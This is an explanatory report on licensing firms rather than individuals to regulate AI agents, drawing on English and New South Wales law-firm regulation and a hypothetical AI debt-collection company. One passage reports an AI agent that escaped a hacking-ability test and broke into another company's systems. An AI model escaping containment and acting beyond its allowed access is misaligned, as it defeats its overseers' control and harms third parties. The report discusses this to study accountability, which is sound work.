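# Licensing Firms Rather Than Individuals as a Model for Regulating AI Agents

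## What does it mean to license a firm instead of a person?

Most professions developed under individual regulation, in which a regulator licenses a named person and disciplines that person for misconduct. Under entity regulation, the regulator authorises, supervises and punishes the organisation that provides the service, either alongside its individual professionals or in place of them. Lawyers are a useful case because New South Wales and England and Wales both moved towards entity regulation in the 2000s, and researchers have had time to study the results. The comparison matters more now that companies sell services that an AI system largely carries out, because the person a regulator would once have licensed may no longer be doing the work.

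### The agent and the people around it

An AI agent is an AI system that acts towards a goal with limited human direction of each step. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) contrasts agents with older AI tools, which produce an output for each request. An agent plans long sequences of actions, uses outside tools and changes course as it goes.

A joinery business with forty unpaid invoices might hire a debt-recovery company that uses an AI agent to collect them. The agent finds overdue bills in the ledger, emails the customers, adds interest, agrees instalment plans and prepares a court claim if a customer still does not pay. The debt-recovery company is the deployer, the organisation that puts an agent to work for customers or for itself. If the joinery business ran the agent on its own books, it would be the deployer. The developer is the organisation that builds the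 AI model or system on which the agent runs. Often one company provides a general-purpose model and another builds it into a product, and the European Union's AI Act gives them separate duties. The debt-recovery company may also have a supervising individual, a named person who is supposed to oversee the agent's work and answer for it.

Most of this example is based on real cases. Thomas (2026) reports in *Future of law* that Garfield.Law, authorised as a law firm in England in 2025, helps businesses pursue debts of up to £10,000. AI agents have also made similar mistakes. Gardhouse and colleagues open with an experiment in which the AI company Anthropic had its model Claude run a small office vending machine. Claude found suppliers and adjusted the stock competently, but it sold metal cubes below cost and offered steep discounts when employees pressed for them. An improved version, running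 at the Wall Street Journal's headquarters, lost more than $1,000 and gave away a games console. A debt agent that gave in to customers as easily would write off money owed to the joiner.

### Licence, liability and discipline

Now suppose the agent threatens to sue a customer who paid three weeks ago. People will ask who is "responsible", but that word covers several things that the law treats separately.

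A licence is permission that somebody must hold before acting. Haupt argues in *Governing A.I.'s Professional Advice* that its core purpose is to ensure competence. In the invoice case, the licensing question is whether the debt-recovery company, or anyone in it, should have been doing this work at all. Liability is the obligation to pay after harm. If the threat cost the customer money, the customer can try to recover it from whoever was at fault. Discipline is punishment by a regulator or tribunal, and the most severe punishment is losing the right to practise. Discipline doesn't require a victim, and if there is one, it may not compensate them.

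These do not all have to fall to the same party or institution. In England and Wales, Parliament moved the power to award redress to unhappy clients from the professional regulators to an ombudsman scheme, according to the Ministry of Justice's *Legal Services Act 2007 Explanatory Notes* (2007). American state courts admit lawyers to practice individually, but New York and New Jersey also discipline whole law firms. They were the only states that did so when Schneyer's *On Further Reflection* examined the system in 2011.

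AI poses a bigger problem for professional discipline than for licensing. A regulator can test an AI system before release, much as it examines a would-be doctor. But Haupt doubts that the threat of sanctions will make software follow professional standards as it does a person. Regulators could discipline the programmers instead, but this fits less well as more of the system's behaviour comes from machine learning rather than anything a programmer wrote. Withdrawing a system's licence would still protect future customers, but it could deter only the people and companies behind the system.

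### Who could hold the licence

One option is to license the AI system itself. The Cicero Institute's *AI Clinical Services Act* (2026), a model bill from an American advocacy group, proposes a Board of Autonomous Clinical Practice and a licensing framework that distinguishes clinical AI services that provide information from those that act autonomously. The board would need a two-thirds majority to pass any rule restricting what the AI may do, so the drafters seem to want the licence to open the market at least as much as to police it. California has taken a more suspicious approach. Since January 2026, it has barred AI products from implying that they hold a health-care licence, and the ban applies to both developers and deployers, according to Simmons & Simmons' *AI View* (2026).

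The traditional candidate for a licence is the individual who supervises the AI. Haupt thinks licensing this professional is enough as long as they supervise the AI that assists them, though she adds that a professional who does not understand the technology is not qualified to supervise it. Where an AI advises without supervision, she would require the system itself to be licensed in advance. Freestanding AI advisers were unusual when she wrote, but in February 2026 the English regulator authorised LawFairy, which Thomas describes as delivering legal services entirely through AI.

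That authorisation went to a firm, the deployer. One reason to license the deployer is that it knows the job. The debt-recovery company knows which customers the agent will write to, decides what the agent may offer them, and can switch it off. The developer generally has more technical expertise and can fix some faults for every user at once. But Gardhouse and colleagues point out that a model's provider cannot fully anticipate risks that arise only once somebody connects the model to particular tools in a particular setting. The AI Act therefore spreads duties along the whole supply chain, mainly through checks borrowed from product-safety law.

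Leaving the matter open creates its own problem, because regulators may not know whom to hold accountable. In Marketplace's *AI pressures professions to accept artificial expertise*, the legal scholar Rebecca Allensworth observed that a bar association might order an unlicensed person to stop writing contracts for other people. When a chatbot drafts the contract, the bar does not know whether to pursue the person who typed the prompt or the company that built the chatbot. ICAEW's *Can AI agents create regulatory compliance risks?* (2026) reports that a joint paper by British regulators in the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum also lists fragmented accountability among the risks of AI agents.

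### Why regulators began with people

The American system regulated individual lawyers partly because solo practice was the norm when it took shape. Schneyer notes that the American Bar Association's first ethics code, of 1908, dealt only with the duties of the individual lawyer. The code did not mention law firms until 1928, when the association added a canon saying that partnerships were "not to be condemned". Most American lawyers still practised alone in the 1950s.

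Lawyers could practise only alone or in partnership with one another, partly as a matter of principle. *Regulating Law Firm Ethics Management* (Parker, Gordon and Mark, 2010) describes a fear that other business structures would dilute individual responsibility and put commercial pressure on lawyers. Partnership also let clients hold the whole firm responsible. *Adopting Law Firm Management Systems to Survive and Thrive* (Fortney and Gordon, 2012) explains in its history of the Australian rules that partners had unlimited liability and each answered for what the others did. Because every partner's own money was at stake, a separate licence for the firm probably looked unnecessary.

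Then firms grew. By the 1980s two-thirds of American lawyers worked alongside other lawyers, often in organisations with branch offices, administrators and central management. 2Civility, a website on legal professionalism, gives an example of the trouble this causes. Each lawyer must make reasonable efforts to keep client information secure, but a junior associate may be able to do little about a large firm's security.

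In 1983, the American Bar Association adopted model rules that required partners to make reasonable efforts to ensure that their firm had measures to keep its lawyers within the ethics code. This was a halfway measure, because the duty concerned the firm's systems but still fell on individuals. Authorities rarely enforced it. Schneyer cites figures from Alabama, which recorded 13 violations of the rule on partners' and supervisors' duties between September 1992 and December 2006, compared with 636 violations of the rule against neglecting a client's case.

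### How the firm became a regulated unit

In 1990 New South Wales let solicitors incorporate, but with unlimited liability and with voting shares for solicitors only, and few did. Rules made in 1994 let them form partnerships with other professions if the lawyers kept majority control and at least 51 per cent of the net income, but few firms did this either. A competition policy review in 1998 found the restrictions anti-competitive, and from 1 July 2001 a legal practice could become an ordinary company with no limits on who owned it.

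Fortney and Gordon describe two conditions that Parliament attached. The company had to appoint at least one legal practitioner director, a qualified lawyer with general responsibility for managing the practice. It also had to have "appropriate management systems", meaning internal procedures to keep its legal services within professional obligations. The statute did not define the term, and the regulator later worked out what it required with the profession. Under this management-based regulation, the firm had to plan and check its own controls, whereas older rules had required or forbidden particular acts.

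Strictly speaking, though, New South Wales regulated firms more than it licensed them. Solicitors needed the Law Society's approval to incorporate under the 1990 law, but under the 2001 law the practice registered with the general company regulator, and the legal regulator checked its management afterwards.

England and Wales went further and required firms to get permission before they could practise. In 2003, the government appointed Sir David Clementi to review how lawyers were regulated. In his *Review of the Regulatory Framework for Legal Services in England and Wales*, Clementi (2004) observed that complaints arose as much from poor business service as from poor legal advice. Delay was the biggest grievance in a consumer survey he cited, though he cautioned that the sample was not representative. He recommended "a shift in emphasis towards regulation of the economic unit", meaning whatever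 form of business the lawyers worked in, from a sole practice to a company.

The Legal Services Act followed in October 2007. It created the Legal Services Board (LSB) to oversee the professional regulators, and it listed the reserved legal activities, such as conducting litigation, that only authorised persons may carry on. It also allowed alternative business structures, which are law firms that non-lawyers wholly or partly own or manage. According to the Ministry of Justice notes, these firms must hold a licence.

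For ordinary solicitors, the change partly meant closer oversight of firms. About 1,500 practices already counted as regulated bodies because they had incorporated, but the Solicitors Regulation Authority (SRA), which regulates solicitors and their firms, called that oversight "fairly nominal". The SRA's *What does "firm-based" regulation mean in practice*, part of a November 2007 policy paper, set out a replacement under which every new firm, including a sole practitioner's, would need authorisation before opening. The SRA meant to transfer existing partnerships, which made up much of the established profession, without a fresh application.

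Firm-based regulation started on 31 March 2009. From then on, the duties that the SRA's code placed on "you" usually applied to the firm as well as the solicitor, as *The long arm of the regulator* (Reid, 2009) explained. The SRA could fine a firm up to £2,000 for minor breaches, and the disciplinary tribunal could impose unlimited fines on firms, their managers and their employees.

### Primary and residual duties

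Individual practitioners were still regulated under all of these reforms. In New South Wales, legal practitioner directors were personally responsible for maintaining management systems, and a director who neglected this duty could lose the right to practise. English solicitors still need personal practising certificates. CILEX's *Regulating your Legal Firm*, guidance from the professional body for legal executives, states that organisations providing reserved services need to be regulated even if each person in them is already regulated individually. The Law Society of British Columbia's *Law Firm Regulation Consultation* similarly describes firm regulation as moving some of the regulator's attention from lawyers to firms.

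Regulators therefore rarely face a pure choice between the firm and the individual, and for AI agents the useful question is who should bear the primary duty and who the residual one. The party with the primary duty must build the controls, and the regulator goes to that party first when the agent fails, without having to find a guilty employee. The others keep residual duties. The supervising individual might still answer for ignoring a warning, for instance, and the developer for a defect in the product. If the debt-recovery company has the primary duty, it must explain why its agent could threaten a customer whose payment was recorded in the ledger, whereas a supervisor with that duty must explain why she did not catch the letter. Both may be fair questions, but whoever expects to face the regulator first has the stronger reason to spend money on prevention.

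The regimes for lawyers rank the firm and the individual less clearly than their labels suggest. Clementi wanted the regulator to focus on the economic unit, but in the same chapter he proposed that each new mixed practice nominate a Head of Legal Practice, a qualified lawyer with overall responsibility for its legal work. He wrote that the regulator "would look first" to this named person.

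## How is a licensed law firm regulated, step by step?

The system that Parliament set up after Clementi's review regulates both the firm and certain named people in it. Suppose the debt-recovery company wants to go to court to recover its clients' unpaid invoices. Conducting litigation is a reserved legal activity, so the company applies to the SRA for authorisation. It has two directors, a solicitor and a software engineer, and an outside investor owns 30 per cent of its shares. It turns over £2 million a year, and the money its AI agent collects passes through the company's bank account before reaching clients.

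### Getting authorised

The SRA authorises three kinds of firm under its Authorisation of Firms Rules. A solicitor who practises alone can run a recognised sole practice. A firm can be a recognised body if all its managers (directors, partners or the equivalent) and owners are legally qualified. A firm with non-lawyers among its managers or owners generally has to be a licensed body, the SRA's term for an alternative business structure (ABS). At least one manager of a licensed body must be an authorised lawyer. The engineer and the investor make the company an ABS.

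The SRA refuses the application unless it is satisfied that the company's managers, owners and governance are suitable for a legal business and that the company will comply with the SRA's rules. It can also consider people who hold no post in the company but may influence those who do. For example, if the investor had also built the AI system, the SRA might want to know how free the directors would be to switch it off.

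The SRA can also grant a licence with conditions, which it can add or change at any time afterwards. It needs a reason, such as a likely risk to clients or the public. A condition can require the firm to take a particular step, restrict its activities, or make it get the SRA's approval before doing something. The SRA could presumably license the company but bar it from giving the agent power to settle claims until the SRA agreed. No rule on conditions mentions AI agents, but the power is broad enough to cover them.

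The SRA must then approve each manager and owner as "fit and proper", which it judges under separate rules on character and suitability. A solicitor with a current practising certificate passes automatically unless there is an investigation or an adverse finding against them, so the company need only notify the SRA about its solicitor director. The engineer needs the full assessment.

The investor faces a check that exists only for an ABS. Anyone who is not an authorised lawyer needs the SRA's approval to hold a "material interest" in one. According to the official *Legal Services Act 2007 Commentary on Sections*, investors need this approval before the firm is licensed, and outsiders who buy such a stake later also need it. The SRA can attach conditions to the shareholding. Some breaches of these ownership rules are criminal offences, and the SRA can suspend or revoke the firm's licence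 because of what a shareholder has done.

In return, an ABS has more freedom in what it sells. A recognised body may sell only legal services and a list of related ones, such as accountancy and estate agency. That list does not apply to an ABS, whose limits depend on its licence.

The company also needs professional indemnity insurance, on minimum terms that the SRA sets, to cover claims against it. If the agent agrees to write off a debt that the joinery business could have recovered, the joiner can claim against the company without having to work out which employee set the agent's limits.

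### The two compliance posts

Every authorised firm must have a compliance officer for legal practice (COLP) and a compliance officer for finance and administration (COFA) at all times, both approved by the SRA. They must consent to the appointment and must normally be managers or employees of the firm. One person can hold both posts. The COLP must be a lawyer who is personally authorised to carry out reserved legal activities. Solicitor News' *What is a COLP?* notes that this includes barristers and chartered legal executives, and that a finance director with no legal qualification can be the COFA. The company would do well to appoint an employed lawyer as COLP, because *Law firm compliance changes* (Poulsen, 2026) reports that the SRA will phase in limits from January 2027 to make compliance officers more independent of those who run firms.

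Paragraph 9.1 of the SRA's Code of Conduct for Firms requires the COLP to take "all reasonable steps" to ensure that the firm keeps to the terms of its authorisation, and that the firm and its managers, employees and owners follow the SRA's rules. The COLP must also take those steps to prevent people the firm employs or contracts with from causing a breach, and to ensure that the SRA hears promptly of any serious breach. Paragraph 9.2 gives the COFA a similar duty for the Accounts Rules, which govern client money.

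In the debt-recovery company, the COLP would need to know who tests the agent's letters, what happens to complaints about them and whether anyone has the authority to stop the agent. The COFA would need to know that money from debtors reaches the right clients. Neither has to guarantee that nothing goes wrong. A COLP who had insisted on proper checks and reported a fault as soon as it came to light could reasonably say that she had done her job, even though a bad letter went out. But holding these posts can also count against a solicitor who faces discipline. Solicitor News describes a case from January 2026 in which the Solicitors Disciplinary Tribunal suspended a solicitor for nine months over unauthorised practice and accounting failures. The tribunal noted that she had enhanced obligations as both COLP and COFA.

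For an ABS, the 2007 Act also provides for these posts, which it calls the Head of Legal Practice and the Head of Finance and Administration. Section 91 of the Act, in *Part 5 Alternative business structures*, requires the Head of Legal Practice to take all reasonable steps to ensure compliance with the licence and to report failures to the licensing authority. The *Commentary on Sections* explains that the head must also take all reasonable steps to ensure that non-lawyers comply with their own duty under section 90. Solicitor News notes that the SRA treats the Head of Legal Practice and the COLP as the same role, so the company does not need to fill four posts.

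A firm that loses a compliance officer has seven days to apply for emergency approval of a replacement. That approval lasts 28 days at first.

The authorisation rules also require a firm to have someone who has practised as a lawyer for at least three years supervise its work, though this person can come from outside the firm. The firm may carry on a reserved activity only "through a person who is entitled to do so". A firm authorised to conduct litigation therefore still needs somebody with a personal right to conduct it, because the firm's authorisation does not extend to everyone, or everything, in the firm.

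### What the firm has to do once it is open

The SRA's current Code of Conduct for Firms, which its board made in December 2024, applies to the company as a business. Paragraph 2.1 requires "effective governance structures, arrangements, systems and controls". These must ensure that the company, its managers and its employees comply with their obligations. They must also prevent owners and contractors from causing breaches and let the compliance officers do their work.

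This is management-based regulation, as in New South Wales. The company, not the SRA, decides how many of the agent's letters to sample and how often to reconcile the ledger, and it keeps records to show that it complied. If the agent then threatens a customer who has already paid, the SRA can ask which control should have caught the mistake. If there was no such control, the company could be in breach for that alone, even if every employee followed instructions.

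Under paragraph 2.3, a firm stays accountable "where your work is carried out through others", including managers, employees and contractors. It cannot avoid regulatory responsibility by showing that a temporary worker or a software supplier made the mistake. The drafters probably had people and companies in mind rather than AI agents. However, the SRA's *Misuse of AI* (2026), a warning notice from August, explains that AI has no separate legal personality and that regulated firms and individuals remain accountable when they use it. The notice lists paragraph 2.3 among the relevant provisions.

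Paragraph 4.4 requires "an effective system for supervising clients' matters". If one conscientious solicitor oversees 4,000 live claims and reads as many of the agent's letters as she can, she may be supervising as well as anyone could, but a company that relied on her alone would struggle to call that an effective system. Paragraph 4.4 allows the SRA to criticise the company for her workload, whereas a duty on the solicitor alone would focus attention on a letter she missed.

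Paragraph 8.1 then makes each of the firm's managers, here its directors, responsible for its compliance with the Code. Where several people share the management, the responsibility is "joint and several", which means each one answers for the whole, not just a share. The engineer could not tell the SRA that legal compliance was her colleague's job, nor could the solicitor director say that the agent was a technical matter. This is one of the more useful provisions for a company built around software, because it gives the person who understands the agent a professional reason to care what it writes.

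### Reporting and inspection

The SRA gets much of its information about a firm from the firm itself. The firm must send an annual return and tell the SRA promptly about signs of serious financial difficulty. It must also report facts that it reasonably believes could amount to a serious breach by anyone a legal regulator supervises, including the firm itself. Nobody may punish an employee for making such a report, even if the SRA takes no action on it.

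If a client suffers harm, the company must explain what happened and put it right if possible. The SRA can also require the company to investigate whether anyone has a claim against it and to tell those people. That could matter with an AI agent, because a fault that produced one wrong letter may have produced hundreds, and most of the people affected would not know.

The company must also make relevant information available for inspection, including information held by third parties whose functions are critical to its legal services. The SRA does not license the developer of the company's AI system, but it can use this duty to see the developer's records. If the agent's logs are stored on the developer's servers, the company needs a contract that lets the SRA see them.

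The SRA plans to vary how closely it supervises firms according to their risk. Rose (2026), in *SRA sets out plan for "comprehensive regulatory supervision function"*, reports that in its draft strategy for 2027 to 2030 the SRA concedes its approach has been "too reactive and narrow" to spot emerging risks early enough. For most firms, supervision would mainly mean sending in routine data, while riskier firms could expect targeted reviews or a period of closer supervision.

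The SRA does not yet have the capacity to do all this. According to Legal Futures' *SRA to explore "alternative regulatory tools" to investigations* (2026), reports of misconduct rose by 45 per cent between November 2022 and October 2025, to 16,499. The SRA has set aside up to £5 million to expand its supervision, but its chief executive, Sarah Rapson, said in November 2026 that it could not yet supervise every higher-risk firm. Its priorities include firms with complex or higher-risk business structures, a group that might include the debt-recovery company. For now, the company could probably run its agent for some time before the SRA examined its controls, unless a complaint or report prompted an earlier examination.

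### Fines

The SRA usually bases a firm's fine on its annual turnover from authorised work in England and Wales. It scores the conduct as less or more serious (1 or 3 points) and the harm or risk of harm as low, medium or high (2, 4 or 6 points). The total puts the case in one of four bands, which run from 0.2 to 5 per cent of that turnover. The SRA can then reduce the fine by up to 40 per cent if the firm admits the breach early, repairs the harm and cooperates. Finally, it checks that the fine removes any profit from the misconduct.

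The guidance gives the example of an invented firm with a turnover of £5 million. The partner in charge of probate work leaves, the usual controls lapse, and the department overcharges several clients by large sums. The SRA rates the harm as high but the firm's conduct as less serious, because the failure was neither deliberate nor reckless. These ratings give 7 points and a basic fine of 3.2 per cent of turnover, or £160,000. The SRA reduces the fine to £96,000 because the firm reported itself and repaid the money. The SRA can fine the firm for letting its controls lapse without showing that its managers meant to overcharge anybody.

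A breach at the same level would cost the debt-recovery company £64,000, or £38,400 with the full discount. The SRA could impose that fine itself because the company is an ABS. If lawyers had owned and managed the whole company, the SRA would have had to take the case to the Solicitors Disciplinary Tribunal, because it can normally fine a traditional firm no more than £25,000. The limit is £250 million for an ABS and £50 million for a person working in one. The limits differ because the two sets of powers come from different Acts, so they don't show how dangerous Parliament thought outside ownership was.

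Since October 2026, the SRA's £25,000 limit on fines has had an exception for economic crime. An Act of 2023 removed the limit for matters such as fraud, money laundering and breaches of financial sanctions, if the conduct began on or after 4 March 2024 (Rose, *SRA moves to take unlimited fining power for economic crime*, 2026). The LSB has since approved the SRA's guidance on using the power (Legal Futures, *Legal Services Board approves SRA approach to unlimited fine power*, 2026). Lawyers at Kingsley Napley have questioned whether the power properly covers breaches of the 2017 Money Laundering Regulations, so its limits may need testing. The old cap still applies to an ordinary failure of supervision at a traditional firm.

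The SRA also fines individuals, based on a percentage of their income. In another example from its guidance, a small firm's compliance officer, who earns £46,000, puts off a required money-laundering risk assessment despite repeated contact from the SRA. The basic fine is £3,680. Personal fines can be much larger. The SRA fined the former owner of Kingly Solicitors, a firm that collapsed, £4 million (Rose, 2026, *FCA adds ban to SRA's £4m fine for collapsed law firm's owner*).

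Only the tribunal can suspend solicitors or strike them off. It can also impose unlimited fines, and it hears appeals against the SRA's decisions. Most cases never reach the tribunal. According to *Financial penalties*, an SRA statement on its powers, the SRA referred 1,741 matters for investigation in 2021/22, imposed 301 sanctions itself, including 49 fines, and sent 76 cases to the tribunal.

Lawyers disagree about whether large fines on firms make sense. In Legal Futures' *Law firm collapses and the peril of large SRA fines* (2026), Iain Miller and Stephen Nelson of Kingsley Napley argue that a fine linked to turnover can be disproportionate to the breach and can damage a law firm more than a shareholder-owned company of similar size. A partnership depends on its partners' confidence, and once some leave, profits fall and others may follow. They point to Weil Gotshal & Manges, a profitable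 firm that decided to close after a series of partners left. Weil's troubles did not come from a fine, so the example shows only that such firms are fragile. The argument also seems weaker for the debt-recovery company, because its main assets are its software and its investor's capital rather than partners who might leave.

### Closing a firm

If fines and conditions are not enough, the SRA can suspend or revoke the firm's authorisation. The grounds include breaking the SRA's rules, withholding information and becoming insolvent. Unless the firm has asked to give up its authorisation, the SRA must first give it at least 28 days' notice and invite it to respond, and client money could be lost in that time.

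In an emergency, the SRA can close a firm and take over its files and client money. It can use this power, called intervention, when it suspects dishonesty, for example. People acting for the SRA secure the files and bank accounts and help clients move their cases elsewhere. At the debt-recovery company, they would also have to deal with the company's AI agent, which might still be writing to debtors and promising them terms.

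Clients may still be short of money at this point, and the fines will not help them because they go to the Treasury. However, the SRA can make grants from the Compensation Fund, which the profession pays into, to people whose money a firm has stolen or failed to account for. Conveyancing News' *The SRA Failed PM Law's Clients. Time to stand up and complain* (2026), a campaigning blog post, reports that the PM Law group closed suddenly in February 2026 with up to £39.5 million of client money missing. By about April, the SRA had paid £9.3 million on 92 claims, and the predicted cost to the fund was £21.5 million. Because other firms and solicitors pay for part of what a failed firm has lost, they have a good reason to want the SRA to be careful about whom it authorises.

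### Who owes which duty

Each solicitor in the company must also follow the SRA's separate code for individuals. The table puts the main duties from the two codes side by side, with paragraph numbers in brackets.

| Who | Quality and controls | Other people's work | Serious breaches |
|---|---|---|---|
| The firm | Competent service (4.2); effective governance and controls (2.1) | Accountable for work done through others (2.3); effective system of supervision (4.4) | Must report them (3.9) |
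| Its managers | Each responsible for the firm's compliance with all its duties (8.1) | The same | The same |
| Its COLP | All reasonable steps to ensure compliance (9.1) | All reasonable steps to stop others causing breaches (9.1) | All reasonable steps to ensure that the SRA receives a prompt report (9.1) |
| Each solicitor | Competent service (3.2); able to justify own decisions (7.2) | Accountable for, and must supervise, the people they manage (3.5) | Must report them (7.7) |

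The firm's duties and the solicitor's overlap a great deal. For conduct in court, the Code for Firms applies paragraphs of the individual code to the firm, as though "you" meant the firm. If the company puts an unarguable claim before a judge, both it and the solicitor who signed the claim may have broken the same rule.

The regime therefore adds firm duties to personal ones, which remain in force. In its warning notice on AI, the SRA starts with the individual's duties to give competent service and supervise work, citing the solicitors' code, and then adds that firms must "in addition" have effective systems and controls.

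When the customer receives a threat over a bill she has paid, the SRA could therefore pursue the company for its missing control, either director for the company's failure, the COLP for not taking reasonable steps, and the supervising solicitor for not supervising. The two codes do not specify which of them it should pursue first.

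## Why might it work better to hold the firm responsible?

The argument for pursuing the company first is that it chooses the AI agent and decides what the agent may do. The company can also see results across thousands of cases, whereas each employee sees only some of them. It has the money to buy safeguards and to compensate people when those safeguards fail. A duty on the company should therefore do more to change what the agent does than the same duty on anyone inside it. However, each step of this argument depends on conditions that a real company may not meet.

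### Who decides what the agent may do

*Accountability Asymmetry and Structural Trust in Autonomous AI Systems* (DeBardeleben, 2026) points out that organisations decide whether to use an AI system, how much authority to give it, what records to keep and which risks to accept. In one of its examples, from July 2026, an agent running on OpenAI models escaped from a test of its hacking ability and broke into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face. The agent took roughly 17,600 actions over several days, and no human directed each one, so looking for an employee behind a particular action would reveal little. But OpenAI had told the agent to attempt advanced hacking, had made it less likely to refuse, and had relied on containment that failed.

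The debt-recovery company makes similar decisions on a smaller scale when it sets its agent's limits, and the supervising solicitor may have to work with whatever settings the directors chose.

A company controls only its own agents, though. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a study for the Australian government, distinguishes systems in which one organisation governs every agent from those in which several organisations' agents interact. In the second kind, failures can emerge that no single organisation can prevent. For example, if customers begin using their own agents to dispute invoices, the two sides' agents could fall into a pattern of offers that nobody designed. The debt-recovery company could still cap what its agent may agree to, or switch it off. Nobody could reasonably expect the company to prevent every such failure, but its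 supervising solicitor would be even less able to do so.

### What one person cannot see

In *Professional Discipline for Law Firms*, Schneyer (1991) began his argument for disciplining firms with American disciplinary records. Sole practitioners made up over four-fifths of the lawyers whom authorities in California, Illinois and the District of Columbia punished in 1981–82, and the rest all came from firms with seven lawyers or fewer. Yet larger firms and their lawyers often faced lawsuits and court sanctions. Schneyer accepted that there were several possible reasons for the difference. For instance, small practices had more of the theft and neglect that lead to complaints, and business clients could take their work elsewhere instead of complaining. But he thought part of the explanation was that lawyers in large firms work in groups.

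When a team does the work, it can be hard to prove who was at fault, and each member has a reason to blame another. Someone reportedly complained to the Illinois authorities that a Chicago firm had written a misleading document for investors. The authorities said they would not investigate unless the complainant identified particular lawyers, and the matter went no further. Even when the authorities can identify a lawyer, they may not want to make a scapegoat of that person for something colleagues would also have done.

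Prosecutors do not always share that reluctance. After an Uber self-driving car killed someone in 2018, people disagreed over whether to blame Uber, the system's manufacturer or the safety driver. The automated system had failed to identify the victim and brake, but the case ended when the driver pleaded guilty to an endangerment charge, according to RAND's *Your New Teammate Is a Machine. Are You Ready?* (2025).

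Schneyer gave most weight to what he called a firm's "ethical infrastructure", meaning the organisation, policies and procedures that affect all its lawyers and cases. One of his examples is Kirkland & Ellis, whose Chicago office was suing uranium suppliers for Westinghouse while its Washington office, working for an oil industry body, collected confidential information from some of the same suppliers. A court removed the firm from the lawsuit. Schneyer presumed that the main fault was the lack of an adequate system for spotting conflicts of interest, rather than the lawyers' ethics.

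Parker, Evans and colleagues explain in *The Ethical Infrastructure of Legal Practice in Larger Law Firms* that no individual in a large firm will personally know whether a colleague is acting for the other side. They also warn that formal ethics systems are useless unless they help individual lawyers exercise their own judgment.

The debt agent's mistakes could be equally hard to see from a single case. A solicitor who finds one letter threatening a customer who has already paid will probably treat it as an isolated error. A company that compares 300 such letters might discover that the agent misreads every payment made by standing order.

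An Arizona case that Schneyer discussed in 2011 illustrates how hard it is to correct a firm's systems through one person. A lawyer named Phillips ran a consumer law firm with 250 employees, 38 of them lawyers, which represented about 33,000 clients between 2004 and 2006. Some of its bankruptcy lawyers missed meetings that their clients had to attend. A hearing officer blamed their caseloads and found that Phillips had broken his duty as a manager by running a business in which such lapses were likely. Two members of the disciplinary commission dissented, partly because fewer than 1 per cent of the firm's cases had shown problems.

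The Arizona Supreme Court rejected Phillips's argument that it was punishing him for other people's mistakes. It imposed 21 probationary conditions, most of which required detailed improvements to the firm's systems. Some conditions were directed at the firm, although it was not a party to the case.

### What a safeguard is worth to the company

The dissenters had a point about perfection, but a 1 per cent error rate can do a lot of damage when an agent handles many cases. Suppose the debt-recovery company handles 100,000 matters a year, makes a mistake in 1 per cent of them, and causes £1,000 of harm with each mistake. The expected harm is £1 million a year. Suppose also that a control costing £300,000 a year, such as a separate check of every letter against the ledger, would halve the number of mistakes. Society would gain from the control because it would prevent £500,000 of harm a year.

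Whether the company gains depends on how much of the harm it expects to pay for. The table shows its expected annual cost in five situations, leaving out insurers' overheads.

| The company's situation | Cost without the control | Cost with the control | Does it buy? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solvent, and pays for every mistake | £1,000,000 | £800,000 | Yes |
| Has only £200,000 to lose | £200,000 | £200,000 | No |
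| Insured, with a premium that reflects its controls | £1,000,000 | £800,000 | Yes |
| Insured, with the same premium whatever it does | £1,000,000 | £1,300,000 | No |
| Solvent, but pays for only 40 per cent of mistakes | £400,000 | £500,000 | No |

The solvent company in the top row does what a regulator would want without anyone telling it which control to buy. Placing the same liability on the supervising solicitor would work less well. She could not authorise a £300,000 purchase and would be unlikely to have £1 million for the victims. The risk to her career might lead her to refuse to approve the agent's work or to resign. That could put useful pressure on the directors, but they would still have to find the money.

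### Companies that cannot pay

The company with £200,000 loses everything whether or not it buys the control, so it has no financial reason to buy it. Its owners might do best to take out the profits each year and let the company fail when the claims arrive. Closing the company may not help much either. Schneyer noted that a dissolved law firm could reopen under a new name with slightly different personnel. A business that consists mainly of software might find this even easier. This is one reason to keep checks on owners and managers as well as on the company.

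A regulator could require the company to hold more capital, but a modest requirement might not change its decision. If the company had £500,000, it could spend £300,000 on the control and then lose the remaining £200,000 to claimants, leaving it no better off than if it had done nothing. The control pays for itself only if the company has more than £800,000 to lose. Below that level, extra capital increases victims' compensation but doesn't make the agent safer.

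Compulsory insurance can solve both problems if the insurer checks the company's controls. An insurer that expected £1 million of claims without the control and £500,000 with it could set its premium accordingly. The company could recover the cost by adding £10 to its fee for each matter without the control, or £8 with it. If customers would not pay the extra £8, the business might not open, and that may be the right result for a service that does so much damage.

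If the insurer charges everyone the same premium, victims get paid but the company has no reason to spend £300,000 on prevention. Schneyer likewise expected liability to encourage better controls, especially where the price and availability of insurance depended on a firm's claims record. Some insurers also ask for particular controls. ALAS, which insures large American law firms, requires each to appoint a partner responsible for preventing losses.

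Fortney and Gordon explain that when New South Wales let law practices become ordinary companies, without the unlimited liability of a partnership, it required them to carry professional liability insurance.

### Mistakes that nobody reports

Even a wealthy company may not buy the control if most of its mistakes never lead to a claim. In the example, it must expect to pay for more than 60 per cent of the harm before the control is worth £300,000. It may pay for less than that when losses are small. Schneyer cites figures from the mid-1980s suggesting that over 70 per cent of the people entitled to damages for legal malpractice in the United States would have received less than $1,000. Few people would sue a law firm for so little, and a customer who pays a bill twice may not realise that an AI agent made a mistake.

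One remedy is to increase the penalty for mistakes that are discovered. If the company pays for two mistakes in every five, charging it £2,500 for each of those two would bring its expected cost back to £1 million. Another remedy is to discover more of the mistakes, for example by using the SRA's power to make a firm look for people who may have claims and tell them. This has the advantage that more victims get their money back.

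However, a company that looks for its own mistakes may expose itself to more claims. If all its mistakes came to light, rather than 40 per cent of them, it would cost the company another £600,000 a year. Under liability alone, a company can therefore save money by keeping poor records. A duty to maintain proper checks reduces this incentive if the regulator enforces it even when no victim has complained. Lower fines for companies that report themselves, as the SRA offers, also help.

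Penalties can also be too high. Suppose fines doubled the cost of each mistake to £2,000. Halving the mistakes would then save the company £1 million, so it might spend £900,000 on a control that prevented only £500,000 of harm. Schneyer considered giving firms a defence if they had taken reasonable precautions, but thought that modest penalties, or pursuing only the individual in some cases, would probably work better. In *Professional Discipline for Law Firms*, a response to Schneyer's proposal, O'Sullivan (2002) pointed out that without such a defence, firms could be disciplined despite having reasonable measures in place.

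The objection carries weight for AI agents, because even good controls will miss some mistakes. The debt-recovery company would still make 500 mistakes a year after buying the control. It makes sense for the company to compensate all 500 victims, since having to pay them makes the control worth buying. But a regulator that also punished the company for each mistake would be treating it much like one that had never bought the control. Discipline seems better suited to a company that had no adequate check.

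### Who ends up paying the fine

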